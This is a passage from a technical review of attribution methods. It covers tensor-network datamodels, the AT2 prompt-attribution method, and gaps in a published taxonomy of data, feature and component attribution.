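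The method has the advantage of accounting for overlap when it selects a group. It picks examples one at a time, and after it picks a photo, a near-copy scores low because it would resolve little of the remaining uncertainty. In practice it maximises how much the group would reduce uncertainty by itself, which is a simpler quantity. Picking greedily is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value of that quantity. Zhang and colleagues' framework could accommodate the basic score by defining *v* as certainty instead of the output, but it cannot accommodate a group score that isn't the sum of its members' scores.

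### Surrogates that are not one linear fit

Two recent methods keep the design of LIME and datamodels but change the fitted model. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, replace the datamodel's weighted sum with a sum of products:

*v*(*z*) ≈ Σ_*r* Π_*j* (*α*ᵣⱼ + *β*ᵣⱼ*z*ⱼ),

where *z*ⱼ is 1 if training group *j* is present and 0 if not. The toy function needs two products, 2*a* and 6*abc*. If any one of 75 planted reviews is enough to teach a shortcut worth 4 points, the function is 4 − 4Π(1 − *z*ⱼ), which also needs only two. A method that lists interactions separately would need terms for groups of every size up to 75.

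This form also makes the game-theoretic scores easy to calculate. Each *z*ⱼ appears at most once in any product, so replacing the *z*ⱼ with probabilities gives Owen's extension of the fitted function. The Banzhaf and Shapley values follow from that extension without further retraining.

Heidari and colleagues tested this on a reasoning task with 24 groups of training data, built so that some groups were redundant and others worked only together. With 512 retrained models, their method predicted new outcomes better than linear and polynomial datamodels did with 1,024. With 1,024 models, which cover about 0.006% of all possible selections, one version of the method had 89% less error than the linear datamodel. The gain was smaller when they fine-tuned a model on facts, a task less obviously designed to suit the method, where the share of variation explained rose from 0.58 to 0.67. The experiments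 scored groups of data, so they do not show that the method would work for 50,000 separate photos.

AT2, the method that Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry introduced, scores the words or sentences in a language model's prompt. Its raw material is the attention that each head pays to them. Simply averaging attention over all heads works for some models and fails badly for others, so AT2 learns how far to trust each head:

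score of source *i* = Σ_*k* *θ*ₖ × (attention of head *k* to source *i*).

To learn the coefficients *θ*ₖ, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ablated random sources 32 times in each of 2,000 training examples, using about 64,000 forward passes, and chose the coefficients that best predicted the effects. Scoring a new example with AT2 takes less than half the time of one forward pass, whereas a separate LIME-style fit needs at least 32 passes for similar accuracy. AT2 therefore takes less total computation than separate fits once it has scored about 2,000 new examples.

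AT2 performed as well as separate fits that used many ablations, even when its coefficients were learned from a general set of instructions rather than the task at hand. The evaluation included the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues designed for data attribution but which was applied here to feature attribution. AT2 learns one coefficient per attention head, but these coefficients aren't component scores, because a head can have a high coefficient when its attention shows which words matter, even if ablating that head would change nothing.

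### Harmless omissions and real gaps

LIMEtree, GPTfluence, tensor-network datamodels and AT2 all predict what happens when elements are absent. Renaming "linear approximation" as "surrogate models" would let that family include all four, so their omission is harmless. These methods even strengthen the case for a shared framework, because a tree, a simulator and a sum of products can all have the same *v*(*S*) as their target. The information score needs a different *v* but not a new family. Omitting similarity retrieval is also harmless, because it doesn't estimate an effect on the output and a classification of attribution methods can reasonably leave it out.

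Additive decompositions are a gap in the classification. Direct logit attribution, a basic tool for studying transformers, has no row in the table, and LRP appears only through a special case. Both methods split the model's actual output into parts, which can differ greatly from the effects of removing the corresponding inputs or components.

The idealised version of TracIn is a counterpart for training data, and Zhang and colleagues list TracIn under path tracing, beside Integrated Gradients. If that row were for additive decompositions, LRP could join Integrated Gradients in the features column, and in the components column direct logit attribution could replace path patching, which fits poorly. The three targets would then parallel each other more closely than they do in the published table.

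Another limitation of the classification is that it takes the elements as given, while sparse autoencoders learn new ones. Steerling-8B goes further by building the new elements into the model. Madsen and colleagues labelled its training text with over 33,000 concepts and placed a layer between the transformer and the output in which each concept adds its own term to the raw score of every word. In that last layer, a concept's contribution to a word's raw score equals the change caused by removing it. Why the network activated the concept still has to be explained separately.
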